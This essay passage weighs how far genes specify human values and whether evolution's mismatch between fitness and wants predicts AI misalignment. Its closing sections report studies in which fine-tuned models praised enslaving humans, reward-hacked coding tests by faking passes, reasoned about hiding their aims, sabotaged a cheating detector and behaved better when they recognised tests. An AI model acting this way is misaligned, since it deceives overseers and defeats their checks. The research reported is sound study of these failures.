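The third step is easier to dispute, because a circuit could find a concept by when it is active rather than where it is. One commenter imagined genes that store a few rough examples of trees. Once the brain had developed, the circuit would connect to whichever neurons responded most to those examples. Turner thought this possible in theory but unlikely to work. He guessed that there was a 4 per cent chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought, raised it to 8 after talking to Ngo, and later lowered it to 3.

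Ordinary learning can make such a connection without stored examples. Suppose signals from sweet food arrive at a fixed place in the brain, and a learning rule strengthens the connections from any neurons that were active just before. After a child has eaten a few mangoes, the neurons for "mango" will trigger an expectation of reward, wherever those neurons are. The genome only has to supply the rule and a signal that reliably follows the thing to be valued; it contains nothing about mangoes.

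Death produces no such signal, since nobody learns from having died. But pain, choking and falling do, so people can learn to fear what causes them. Pope thinks that people then dislike death because it would end everything else they value. He would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal for the same reason, though none of his ancestors faced that danger. He also points out that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. If genes prepared people to fear death, children should fear it as soon as they understand the concept.

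Kulveit objected that Turner had overlooked the body. Animals had chemical systems for regulating hunger, mating and responses to danger long before they had a cortex. In humans, these systems still produce bodily sensations, which the cortex learns to predict. When someone sees a threatening stranger with a weapon, their heart races, and they learn to associate the concept of an armed stranger with fear as they form it. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the process works for abstract concepts.

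Kulveit's mechanism resembles the mango example but uses a racing heart instead of a sweet taste. It makes indirect influence more plausible but doesn't show that genes can locate a concept. Part of the disagreement is about words, as Ngo suspected, because one person may call a method roundabout while another calls it direct specification.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner developed this argument into shard theory, which they published in September 2022. They assumed that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random and learn what they do, that the brain learns by predicting its own inputs, and that it learns from reward. They concluded that human values are "contextually activated heuristics" that grow out of crude, innate reward circuits.

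For example, when a baby happens to get juice in its mouth, the sugar triggers an innate reward. The reward strengthens whatever the baby was doing and perceiving just before, such as reaching for a cup it could see. Later, when the child knows that juice is in the fridge and that parents can open fridges, the same tendency favours asking a parent. Pope and Turner call such a learned tendency a shard. The child also acquires shards about friends, toys and praise, and each influences decisions in the situations that activate it.

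By this account, people don't try to maximise reward as such. A reader of the theory pointed out that many people know an electrode in the brain's reward centres could give them enormous pleasure, but almost nobody wants one. By the time people first hear of the electrode, they already care about their friends and their work, and it would interfere with both.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that billions of people do chase easy rewards, through social media, video games and drugs. He thought a theory of human values should explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl while others don't. Shard theory can't do this unless someone specifies the innate rewards and how they vary from person to person.

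### Byrnes's steering system

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex, and a steering system, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes determine which parts of the cortex connect to which, but he thinks the fine connections within each part start out random. He compares the cortex at this stage to an untrained image-recognition network whose layers engineers have already put in order.

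The steering system contains hundreds or thousands of small groups of neurons with specific innate jobs. For example, when a person is short of food, one connection reduces the energy the body uses to keep warm. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and dislikes would take millions or billions. He has no gene for liking a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River or his neighbour Dani, though genes for taste and for a sense of beauty probably contributed to these preferences.

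The steering system can't read the concepts that the cortex has learned, but it can send signals that train the cortex to make predictions. Byrnes has sketched how this might allow innate circuits to respond to another person's pain:

1. An innate detector responds to simple signs of people, such as faces and voices.
2. Part of the learning system is trained to predict when this detector will respond. It later becomes active when someone merely thinks about a person.
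3. Another part is trained to predict the learner's own pain. It also becomes active when the learner imagines a rock landing on somebody else's foot.
4. If both predictions arrive together, an innate circuit can make the thought unpleasant.

The combination roughly means "someone else is in pain", though no gene specifies that concept. Byrnes also supposes that the innate reaction depends on whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy, which would explain why people sometimes enjoy a rival's misfortune. If he is right, selection could favour kindness and spite through small changes to one circuit. Nobody has yet traced such a circuit in the human brain.

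### The case for specialised modules

Many evolutionary psychologists expect genes to specify much more. They begin with a problem that ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate or recognising relatives, and look for a mechanism that evolved to solve it. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found the field, argued that a general learner would never solve some of these problems. For instance, children of siblings have more genetic diseases, but nobody could discover this by trial and error in time to benefit from it.

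People generally avoid mating with siblings. In the 1890s, Edvard Westermarck proposed that people feel little sexual attraction to anyone they lived with in early childhood. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf later tested this in Taiwan, where some families adopted infant girls and raised them as future wives for their sons. These couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met as adults. The mechanism can therefore use shared childhood as a sign of kinship, without needing the concept of a sibling, and it makes mistakes when unrelated children grow up together.

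Selection could install this kind of value even if Turner is right. It is also more specific than the word "crude" in shard theory suggests, because it connects a particular kind of childhood experience to a particular feeling many years later.

Other supposed modules have turned out to depend heavily on learning. Newer work suggests that people innately tend to notice the shapes of snakes and spiders, which makes them more likely to learn to fear these animals. Psychologists once thought the fear itself was innate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it as an example of a process that knowledge can't change. But when researchers compared 16 societies in the 1960s, American students needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly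 saw the illusion. The researchers suspected that growing up among buildings with square corners creates the illusion.

Cosmides and Tooby thought that genes don't specify what the environment reliably supplies. Children everywhere see dropped objects fall, so genes don't have to specify that objects fall. A trait that every adult has may therefore be learned. Miller reported this argument in reply to Pope and Turner, but warned that calling such traits "learned" discourages people from asking what the learning evolved to do.

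### What the fur coat shows

Yudkowsky used the example of animals that grow thicker coats in the cold to argue that responding to the environment takes innate machinery. In Alexander and Yudkowsky's conversation, he applied this to the Soviet attempt to raise a selfless "New Soviet Human". He thought the attempt failed because human brains had no innate parts that Soviet training could assemble into such a person. In his view, people inherit an inner language in which morals can be written, rather than the morals themselves.

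Byrnes objected that the Soviet example conflates the claim that adults can shape a child however they like by controlling rewards with the claim that people acquire their values by learning from reward. The Soviet failure is evidence only against the first claim, because the reward function is inside the child's head. A parent can withhold dessert now and then, but a child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded by them hundreds of times a day.

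According to shard theory, learning itself requires innate machinery, so the example of the winter coat doesn't refute it. To grow a coat in winter, an animal needs temperature sensors in its skin, a threshold and a signal to its hair follicles. Genes can build this response because the sensors and follicles develop in predictable places. An aversion to theft is harder to specify, because a child has to understand who owns what to recognise theft, and no sensor in the body detects ownership.

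Yudkowsky's inner language could still exist if its words are feelings such as shame, sympathy and anger. Genes could supply those feelings, and experience could determine what people feel them about. This view would be fairly close to Byrnes's, though Yudkowsky expects more of the assembly to be innate.

### The card puzzle

The most specific experimental result Yudkowsky named as evidence for innate social machinery came from the Wason selection task. Suppose four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct choices are the D and the 7, because only those cards could break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people choose correctly.

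In another version of the puzzle, the cards stand for four people in a bar and read "beer", "cola", "25 years old" and "16 years old". The rule is "if you drink alcohol, you must be over 18". The puzzle has the same form, but about three quarters of people correctly choose the beer and the 16-year-old. Cosmides and Tooby attributed the difference to an innate mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

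Another explanation is that people already know the drinking rule. Cosmides and Tooby answered that people do badly with other everyday topics, such as "if a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway". Byrnes found this unconvincing because anyone can guess the rule from the words "alcohol" and "under 18", but nobody could guess a rule from "Boston" and "subway". He predicted that people would also do well with "if the stove is hot, then I shouldn't put my hand on it", which involves no cheating.

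Experiments have largely confirmed this prediction. People do well with safety rules, such as wearing protective equipment for dangerous work. Cosmides and Tooby explain this with a second innate mechanism for managing hazards. Byrnes explains both results with a single claim, that people reason well about rules whose purpose they understand.

Cosmides had better evidence than the drinking rule. She invented a tribe in which a man who eats cassava root, a prized food, must have a tattoo that shows he is married. Most people solved this version, though they had never heard the rule. When she reversed it to "if a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root", most people still looked for untattooed men eating cassava, which was now the wrong answer. They were looking for cheats, not applying logic. Familiarity with this particular rule can't explain the result, but familiarity with similar rules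 might, since by adulthood people have met thousands of rules about what they must do to get something they want.

After brain damage, a patient known as R.M. solved 70 per cent of puzzles about safety rules but only 39 per cent of those about social exchange. The two abilities seem to depend partly on different brain tissue, at least in this patient. But learning can also produce this kind of separation. Some strokes destroy the ability to read while leaving speech intact, and writing is far too recent for selection to have built a module for reading.

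Language models are a further test, because the evolution of social animals did not shape their starting weights. One reader of Yudkowsky's conversation gave the Wason task to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The model failed a standard version ten times out of ten but solved a version about hands on hot stoves nine times out of ten. Researchers also found that language models of that period did better on the task when its content was realistic.

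The stove test wasn't an entirely fair comparison, because its wording differed from the standard version's as well as its topic. The standard version gives a rule and leaves the solver to work out what would break it, while the stove version asked which cards to turn over to see if anyone had a hand on a hot stove. That wording may have helped as much as the topic. Language models also learn from text written by people, so if people have an innate detector for cheats, the models may have picked up its effects. Even so, the results show that a difference in performance between realistic and abstract versions doesn't prove there is an innate module.

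Later models are less informative because they usually solve the version with letters and numbers too, so the gap has mostly closed, and because their training data includes many explanations of the puzzle. The card puzzle therefore does not settle the origin of cheat detection. Byrnes thinks people may have innate adaptations for it, but expects these adaptations to work through the reward function.

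### How a chick finds its mother

Filial imprinting is a better test case because researchers have located part of its circuitry. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving object it sees for long enough, and it soon prefers that object to all others. The object is normally its mother, but in experiments it can be a person or a red box.

Gabriel Horn and colleagues traced this learning to a small region of the chick's forebrain. Chicks with damage there can't learn to prefer a particular box. But they still come to prefer a stuffed hen to a box, so this preference must depend on something else. Mark Johnson and Horn found that chicks also approach a hen whose body parts have been rearranged, as long as the head and neck are intact.

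Chicks therefore have two mechanisms. A crude, innate preference directs them towards things with a head and neck, and a learning mechanism stores what their own mother looks like. Genes couldn't store her appearance, because it varies from hen to hen. The innate preference only needs to be accurate for the first few days, when the nearest thing with a head and neck is almost always their mother.

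One of Turner's commenters thought genes generally solve the problem this way, with a simple innate circuit that picks out roughly the right thing at the right age and a learned circuit that then takes over. He extended the idea to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy. Turner replied that imprinting starts from something the chick can see, so it doesn't show that genes can find an abstract concept. Both are right about the chick, but applying the idea to jealousy would require a sign that someone's partner is attracted to another person. The commenter suggested gaze, smiles, laughter and touch, but nobody has tested his proposal as thoroughly as Horn and colleagues tested imprinting.

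Human babies seem to have something similar. Within hours of birth, their gaze follows a simple pattern of two eyes and a mouth further than it follows the same shapes jumbled. This preference gives the brain many views of faces, from which it can learn to tell people apart.

Even innate behaviour that looks simple can have a complicated origin. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz considered a chick's pecking innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that the movements begin to develop in the egg. He argued that calling a behaviour innate does not help explain how it develops. Lehrman's objection helped persuade Turner to lower his estimate to 3 per cent.

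### What heritable values imply

Miller attacked shard theory from another direction in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins have the same genetic variants, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, a simple estimate is

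heritability = 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50

Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made almost no difference. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable. Miller considers this incompatible with a theory in which genes supply only a few crude rewards and experience determines everything else. He adds that the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood, whereas he would expect it to fall if genes only set the starting point.

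Turner answered that a trait can be heritable even if the genome doesn't encode its content. Mathematical ability is heritable, though our ancestors didn't need algebra to survive. Genes could affect it through general settings, such as how fast certain brain regions learn. Or suppose a gene variant makes new experiences slightly more rewarding. Carriers might try more foreign food, travel more and end up with different political views. A twin study would find all three heritable, even though the genome doesn't encode any of them.

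Genes can also specify a trait that has low heritability. Genes clearly specify two legs, but most people with fewer than two lost one through an accident or illness, so the number of legs has low heritability. Similarly, a value that genes gave to everyone would produce no heritable differences, so we can't use heritability to determine which values the genome specifies for the whole species.

Byrnes also found the rise with age unsurprising. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt those ideas before hearing of them. Adults have come across more ideas and ways of living, so they have had more chances to find the ones that suit them.

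Another of Miller's objections is easier to answer. Turner had written that the genome can't "scan" a brain to find a concept, and Miller replied in *The heritability of human values* that genes never scan a spine or a heart either, yet selection built both. But the cells that form a spine follow chemical signals in the embryo, and the process doesn't depend on what the animal will learn. Pope explained that he and Turner were describing a limit on how a fixed circuit can interact with learned concepts. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values, which is almost exactly Miller's average.

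The twin data is harder to reconcile with Alexander's initial explanation of honesty, in which parents punish stealing and the lesson stays with the child for life. If values formed this way, children raised in the same home should resemble each other more than their genes predict. Byrnes thinks people instead keep adjusting to whatever their innate rewards favour in their current surroundings. However, twin studies only measure the effects of differences between families. If nearly all parents punish stealing, these studies can't show how much the punishment matters.

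### How long is the innate list?

In *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, Wentworth estimated how much innate information human values require. As one listener restated it, the genome is so small that the unlearned part of human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of items like a "fuzzy face detector". Wentworth distinguishes values from their generators, the innate items that produce values from a lifetime of experience. Values can therefore be very complicated even if their generators are simple.

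By a rough calculation, the size of the genome alone doesn't limit the list to hundreds. Suppose a face detector consists of a 10 by 10 grid of points, each light or dark, plus 100 bits that specify what to connect it to. That makes 200 bits, so a thousand such detectors would take up 25 kilobytes, which would fit 300 times into Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes of wiring code. Byrnes's thousands of lines would take up a small part of the wiring code too, about 200 kilobytes if we assume 5,000 lines of 40 characters. An estimate of the list's length also depends on how much of the genome concerns values and how many genes it takes to build one detector.

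Wentworth left out genes for general biology, such as those that humans share with plants. One reader objected that these genes affect values too. Thyroid problems alter people's moods, and people would probably care about different things if they felt no pain or went through adolescence in two days. This makes it hard to say which genes belong among the generators of values. Others pointed out that Stone Age people had much the same genes as we do but different values. Wentworth answered that culture reaches people through their surroundings, so it counts as learned information.

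*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* also uses the size of the genome as an upper limit on the complexity of human values, leaving social context aside. Its high estimate, which includes what people have written down, assumes a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects. At 3,000 characters a page, these would take up 30 gigabytes, 40 times what the genome can hold. It also points out that zookeepers can look after and breed most animals without analysing their genomes. Learning what an animal wants can be much easier than working out how its genes make it want that.

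### What selection pressure predicts

Knowing that selection favoured some result tells us most about a value when the senses or the body supplied a reliable sign of that result. Where they did, people tend to value the sign, and they go on doing so when it misleads them:

| What selection favoured | Available sign | When the sign misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Eating food rich in energy | Sweet taste | People enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy |
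| Avoiding falls | Sight of a steep drop | People feel afraid behind strong glass |
| Not mating with siblings | Shared early childhood | Unrelated children raised together feel little attraction |
| Caring for one's own children | A baby's face and cries, and familiarity | People love adopted children and pets |
| Staying alive | Pain, choking, fear | People smoke, because the damage doesn't hurt for decades |
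| Leaving many descendants | None for the number itself | People want sex and use contraception |

Selection pressure is a good guide to the first four rows because each sign was available to every ancestor and rarely wrong. It lets us predict that people will have some feeling about food, heights, siblings and babies, and it helps us predict when that feeling will misfire. For the last two rows, it is a better guide to what our ancestors did than to what people want. Our ancestors generally avoided death and left descendants, but they could do both without valuing survival or descendants as such.

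Selection pressure is a worse guide to values that depend on abstract ideas, such as fairness, loyalty to a nation or respect for property. Several innate feelings could lead to the same rule, and the same feelings could support different rules in different societies. We also can't use selection pressure to determine whether a universal value came from genes or from shared experiences.

The aversion to stealing falls between these cases. Getting caught comes with obvious signs, such as an angry face and a loud voice, so genes could easily help a child learn not to get caught. An unseen theft produces no such signs, but the genome could still favour "don't steal" if children imagine how the victim will feel and find the thought unpleasant, as in Byrnes's sketch. Whether a child ends up honest would then depend partly on whether the child thinks of the victim.

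## Does the gap between genetic fitness and human wants tell us about trained AI?

Selection favoured people who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting sex, sweet food and the company of their own children instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way. Pope thinks the human case has causes that don't apply to AI. Since 2025, researchers have also studied the question directly by training models to do one thing and testing what else changes.

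### From Oreos to AI goals

Soares gave a short version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, using the example of people's taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to eat healthily and now leads them to Oreos and Doritos. People had always pursued something slightly different from what was good for them, but the difference became large only when technology gave them new options. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down in the same way.

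The argument has four steps:

1. Selection responds to what animals do, whatever their reasons for doing it.
2. Different motives can produce the same behaviour. An ape that likes ripe fruit eats the same fruit as an ape that wants grandchildren and knows that fruit will help.
3. Selection can't tell such motives apart, so it tends to keep whichever is easiest to build.
4. When new options appear, the motives lead to different behaviour.

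Training likewise scores what an AI does. A model that helps people because it wants them to do well can get the same score as one that only wants their approval. If the second model later finds an easier way to get approval, it may stop helping.

None of these steps depends on genome size. They would apply equally to a process that set every synapse directly, as long as it could evaluate only behaviour.

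One objection is that many people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people care about family, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes. They add that people have accepted every technology that offered them more of what they like to the detriment of their genes, and that people might one day even give up their DNA for longer and healthier lives.

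*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum essay, rejects this distinction between traits and genes. It argues that selection favours inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal that stored extra copies of its DNA in every cell would have more DNA but no more young, so selection wouldn't favour it. Someone who wants to pass on their traits therefore wants something close to what selection favours. This correction is fair, but what people want still differs greatly from what selection favours. A man who wanted above all to pass on his traits would donate sperm to every clinic that accepted him, and very few men do.

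The forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as an enormous success by evolution's standard. There are about 8 billion people and fewer than half a million chimpanzees. But a species can succeed by that standard without wanting genetic fitness, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear exactly this in AI, that a system will score well while wanting something else. Human success may also soon decline, since more than half of all countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady. At most, the size of the human population shows that a mismatch between fitness and wants can last a long time without doing much damage.

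### Pope's separate training runs

Pope's main objection, in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), is that the change from ancestral to modern life is unlike the case that worries people about AI. They worry about what happens when developers train a system in one setting and then use the same system in another. Each baby's brain learns afresh, so ancient and modern people are like two systems trained separately on different data.

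For example, a modern child comes to like ice cream because innate circuits reward eating it, which is how rewards normally work. The child wasn't trained to want gazelle meat before suddenly switching to ice cream. Pope's lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits this can be hard, because developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know.

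Pope expects two systems trained on different data to differ more than one system does between settings. If so, treating human history as a single training run makes AI look less predictable than it is.

He is right about ice cream, since a forager who had never tasted it wouldn't crave it. Contraception fits his account less well. The United States approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and many of the women who took it had formed their wishes about sex and family before it was available. Births per woman fell from about 3.7 that year to 1.7 in 1976, though the pill was only one of several causes. These women did learn in one setting and then enter another, where they had fewer children. Their motives needn't have changed, which is what Soares's argument predicts.

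Pope could answer that these women's brains had never learned to aim at fitness. Nothing went wrong by the standard of their innate rewards. The example therefore shows one system behaving differently in a new setting, but not abandoning what its learning had rewarded.

A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether he was simply proposing to use the right reward function. The commenter worried that examples can fit two rules equally well. On the savannah, "eat fruit, honey and meat" and "eat whatever is sweet or fatty" pick out the same foods, but only the second rule includes ice cream. Pope replied that he wasn't proposing anything, only arguing that ice cream doesn't illustrate the kind of failure Yudkowsky needs for his argument.

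### What selection could not do

Pope's second objection is that selection had no realistic chance of making people want fitness. Selection can only favour a trait that some individuals have and others lack. None of our ancestors had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which the biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, so they could not differ in how much they valued it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

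Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out that early humans couldn't see DNA or work out that it existed, so to make them want to spread it, the genome would have had to describe DNA and how their actions affected it.

Gradient descent doesn't face this obstacle. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text about what people value before they train it to be an assistant, so the model already has the relevant concepts when the rewards begin. Gradient descent can also correct a particular behaviour, such as insulting a user, whereas selection can only change the reward circuits of later generations.

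*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution's failure to make humans want genetic fitness is little evidence about trained AI. No genome of reasonable size could guarantee that an adult will want something so abstract. But some possible brains do want it, and gradient descent works on the equivalent of the brain. The human case would be more relevant if engineers tried to produce a good AI solely by choosing its architecture and learning rate, but nobody does this.

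This weakens the evolutionary argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a network can understand friendliness without being friendly. Most people who learn about genetic fitness also go on wanting what they wanted before. But they learn about it after years of rewards have shaped their wants, while a language model has concepts such as honesty before rewards start to shape it. So we can't infer from human indifference to fitness what happens when a learner has the concept before the rewards.

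Correction has limits too, because training can only correct behaviour that occurs in training and that the grader recognises as bad. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10 million. The chance that this happens even once in a million training conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

If people then hold 10 million conversations a day with the model, the harm will happen about once a day. More training conversations would help with harm this rare, but not with harmful behaviour that appears only in circumstances developers can't recreate, such as a real chance for the model to escape their control.

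### Is fitness an odder target than reward?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala questioned whether selection had a target. Selection has favoured opposite traits at different times. Dark moths survive better on sooty trees and pale moths on clean ones. Some bacteria do well by making a poison and its antidote, but in other conditions those that save their energy do better. Engineers who train a network to label pictures, by contrast, always want the correct label. Sotala argued that if AI training resembles evolution, this consistency should make AIs more likely than humans to do what they were selected to do.

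A commenter replied that reinforcement learning is just as changeable. A program that learns the board game Go by playing copies of itself may win with a certain trick until the copies learn to defend against it. The program then gets its reward by playing differently, but the reward is still for winning. Sotala answered that a won game of Go always looks much the same, because the winner has more territory. He thought the bacteria were more like a program rewarded first for winning and later for losing.

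The commenter seems right about reinforcement learning. Making poison is a tactic, and the bacterium's score is the number of descendants it leaves. In both evolution and reinforcement learning, a single number determines what spreads or grows stronger, while the environment determines which behaviour raises that number. Sotala's point applies better to a network that learns from fixed labels. Developers of language models also change what they reward between training stages, from predicting text to pleasing human judges to passing automatic tests.

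The two largely agreed on a more modest claim, that a behaviour which evolved for a purpose can continue after it stops serving that purpose. Sotala rejected the further claim that human history gives a strong reason to expect AIs to depart from their training beyond recognition. People today still want food, love and respect, and modern readers can understand why Homer's characters act as they do.

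The commenter pointed out that old motives can produce new actions. People have always feared death and cared about others, but for most of history nobody could eliminate a disease. Once people understood infection well enough, they eradicated smallpox. Sotala replied that our distant ancestors would have welcomed the eradication.

They would have cheered because they shared the motives behind the campaign. An AI's developers can't count on the AI sharing their motives. If training never gave it quite the motives they intended, it might keep exactly the motives it had in training and still do things that horrify them. The continuity between ancient and modern people is therefore reassuring about AI only to the extent that training gets the motives right.

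### A designer in evolution's place

A version of the argument in the comments under a 2023 post by Soares avoids several of these objections. One reader had objected that evolution doesn't grow minds, only their settings. Another answered by replacing evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who lives on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants humans to have high genetic fitness.

Ev first designs a powerful learning algorithm for the brain, then writes a reward function. She wants people to avoid injury, so she makes pain unpleasant. She wants them to eat energy-rich food, so she puts sweetness detectors on the tongue and makes their signals pleasant, especially when a person is hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts a few settings, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

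When she returns, some of them refuse to walk under ladders or care intensely about their tattoos. They eat ice cream and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce their appetite. Every part of her design was sensible, but she couldn't foresee what people would invent.

In this story, Ev corresponds to AI programmers and a human lifetime to AI training, which is the matching Pope prefers. It also doesn't matter how much information Ev can put into the brain. She could write a reward function a thousand times longer and still fail to mention ice cream. Her design is weak because she lacks foresight, so passing more information to the learner wouldn't necessarily fix it.

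Unlike Ev in the story, real developers don't have to leave for 100,000 years. If she had come back every week, she could have seen the first ice cream parlour and changed how people respond to sugar. The example is therefore a better guide to AIs that act and learn for long periods without supervision than to a model whose developers can inspect and retrain it. But regular visits would help only if Ev noticed problems in time and people let her change them, and those who enjoy ice cream might object.

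### Breeding as a middle case

In 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested animal breeding as a better comparison, because breeders, like AI developers, deliberately choose what to reward. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have stayed that way across the whole range of present human behaviour. He also thought that if the smartest of these friendly humans had kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might have failed only at abilities far beyond ours.

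An experiment on foxes shows that breeding can change behaviour quickly, without anyone having to give the animals the concept of a good pet. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began a programme in Siberia that allowed only the tamest foxes to breed. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. The figure was 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and at least 70 per cent by the late 1990s.

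A forum writer later extended the comparison to dogs. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The writer argued that dogs adapted to the surroundings people gave them, and that we should judge a trained model in the same way. On this view, complaining that humans don't maximise fitness in every setting is like complaining that a model doesn't try to maximise its reward signal everywhere.

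The writer expected gradient descent to do better than breeding, because breeders have to wait for useful variation. Developers also have more control than parents because they can choose what to reward, while parents can't rewrite the innate reward circuits that can make a child enjoy bullying.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reach a similar conclusion in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that AI development resembles domestication, in which people with foresight can select for docility, so even fierce competition between companies needn't produce selfish AIs. They make an exception for AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which they consider a grave danger.

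Breeding also has side effects. Breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, gave the tiger's coat as another example of a side effect of selection. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so the coat hides the tiger from them, but people see a bright orange animal. Selection had shaped the coat only for how it looked to the tiger's prey. Training may similarly leave an AI with features that no test detects and that matter later. The employee thought this more likely in AI than in dogs, because breeders start with an animal they already know well.

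A critic replied that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, so a trained model won't behave bizarrely in every situation it wasn't tested in. He saw the danger in developers' choice of training data, because the simplest rule that fits the data might not be the one they want. The pug fits both views, since its breathing trouble followed from its flat face and anyone who understood dogs' airways could have foreseen it.

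Dogs may also be safe partly because they are weak. The forum writer imagined superintelligent dogs that replaced humanity with ideal owners who never tired of playing fetch. Dogs also don't know when a breeder is assessing them, whereas a capable AI may know when people are testing it and behave accordingly.

### What happens when researchers change the training

Experiments on language models can show whether the finer control of gradient descent produces the motives that developers intend. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they then asked it about other subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.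 On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, 6 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned.

Betley and colleagues then trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy showed no such broad change. Both copies learned to write the same code, but they came to differ in other ways, depending on what the code implied about whoever wrote it. By the time *Nature* published the work in January 2026, the highest rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent, in a newer model.

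In a later experiment unrelated to harm, Betley and others trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. For instance, it named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

In these experiments, researchers wrote the misleading examples themselves. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where they knew it could cheat. One way to cheat was to make the program stop early with a signal that the tests had passed.

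The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned about hiding its true aims. When they had it work on the code for their research project, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating 12 per cent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks by itself as an agent.

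The best remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

In October 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues showed how this works with a harmless example. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training instructions said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still used capitals. The instruction already made the model likely to answer in Spanish, so training changed the model less to produce it. Similarly, in the Anthropic experiment, permission to cheat made cheating a matter of following instructions rather than a sign of a dishonest character.

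Other results support Pope's belief that developers can correct what they find. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo most of the damage from training like Betley's. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 to reason about rules against acting covertly. Its rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so part of the improvement may not extend to real use.

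The experiments support Yudkowsky and Soares on one point. Gradient descent usually produced the behaviour it rewarded, but models that learned the same behaviour acted differently in other situations. Developers could control every weight without having equal control over the models' motives, or at least over the patterns of behaviour from which we infer motives.

The side effects don't look much like those of evolution, however. The models seem to have done something like inferring what sort of person writes sabotaged code, because they had already learned about such people from human writing. A child who enjoys sugar makes no such inference about people who eat it. The models also misbehaved in a recognisably human way, as a villain or a cheat would, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use the human case to predict strange goals that nobody intended. A single sentence in the instructions could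 change the result, which has no counterpart in natural selection.

These experiments have limits too. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model instructions for cheating and chose tasks it could cheat on. All the researchers measured only what models said and did, so a model would have looked well behaved if none of the tests brought out its hidden motive.

### How much weight the human case keeps

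*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the appeal to evolution with estimating a war's casualties from the average of past wars. That average is a reasonable starting point before the war begins, but once it is under way, even poor reports from the front are better evidence. Pope estimated in 2022 that evolution should supply about 4 per cent of the evidence on how an AI's values relate to its training, and learning within a human lifetime about 60 per cent. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI.

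Evolution should now count for almost nothing as evidence about models that researchers can train and test. We can't learn from it how often training on flawed code makes a model hostile, or that asking for the same code for a class in the training prompts prevents this. We also no longer need it to prove that training for one thing can produce something else, because the Anthropic model is an example of this in a trained AI.

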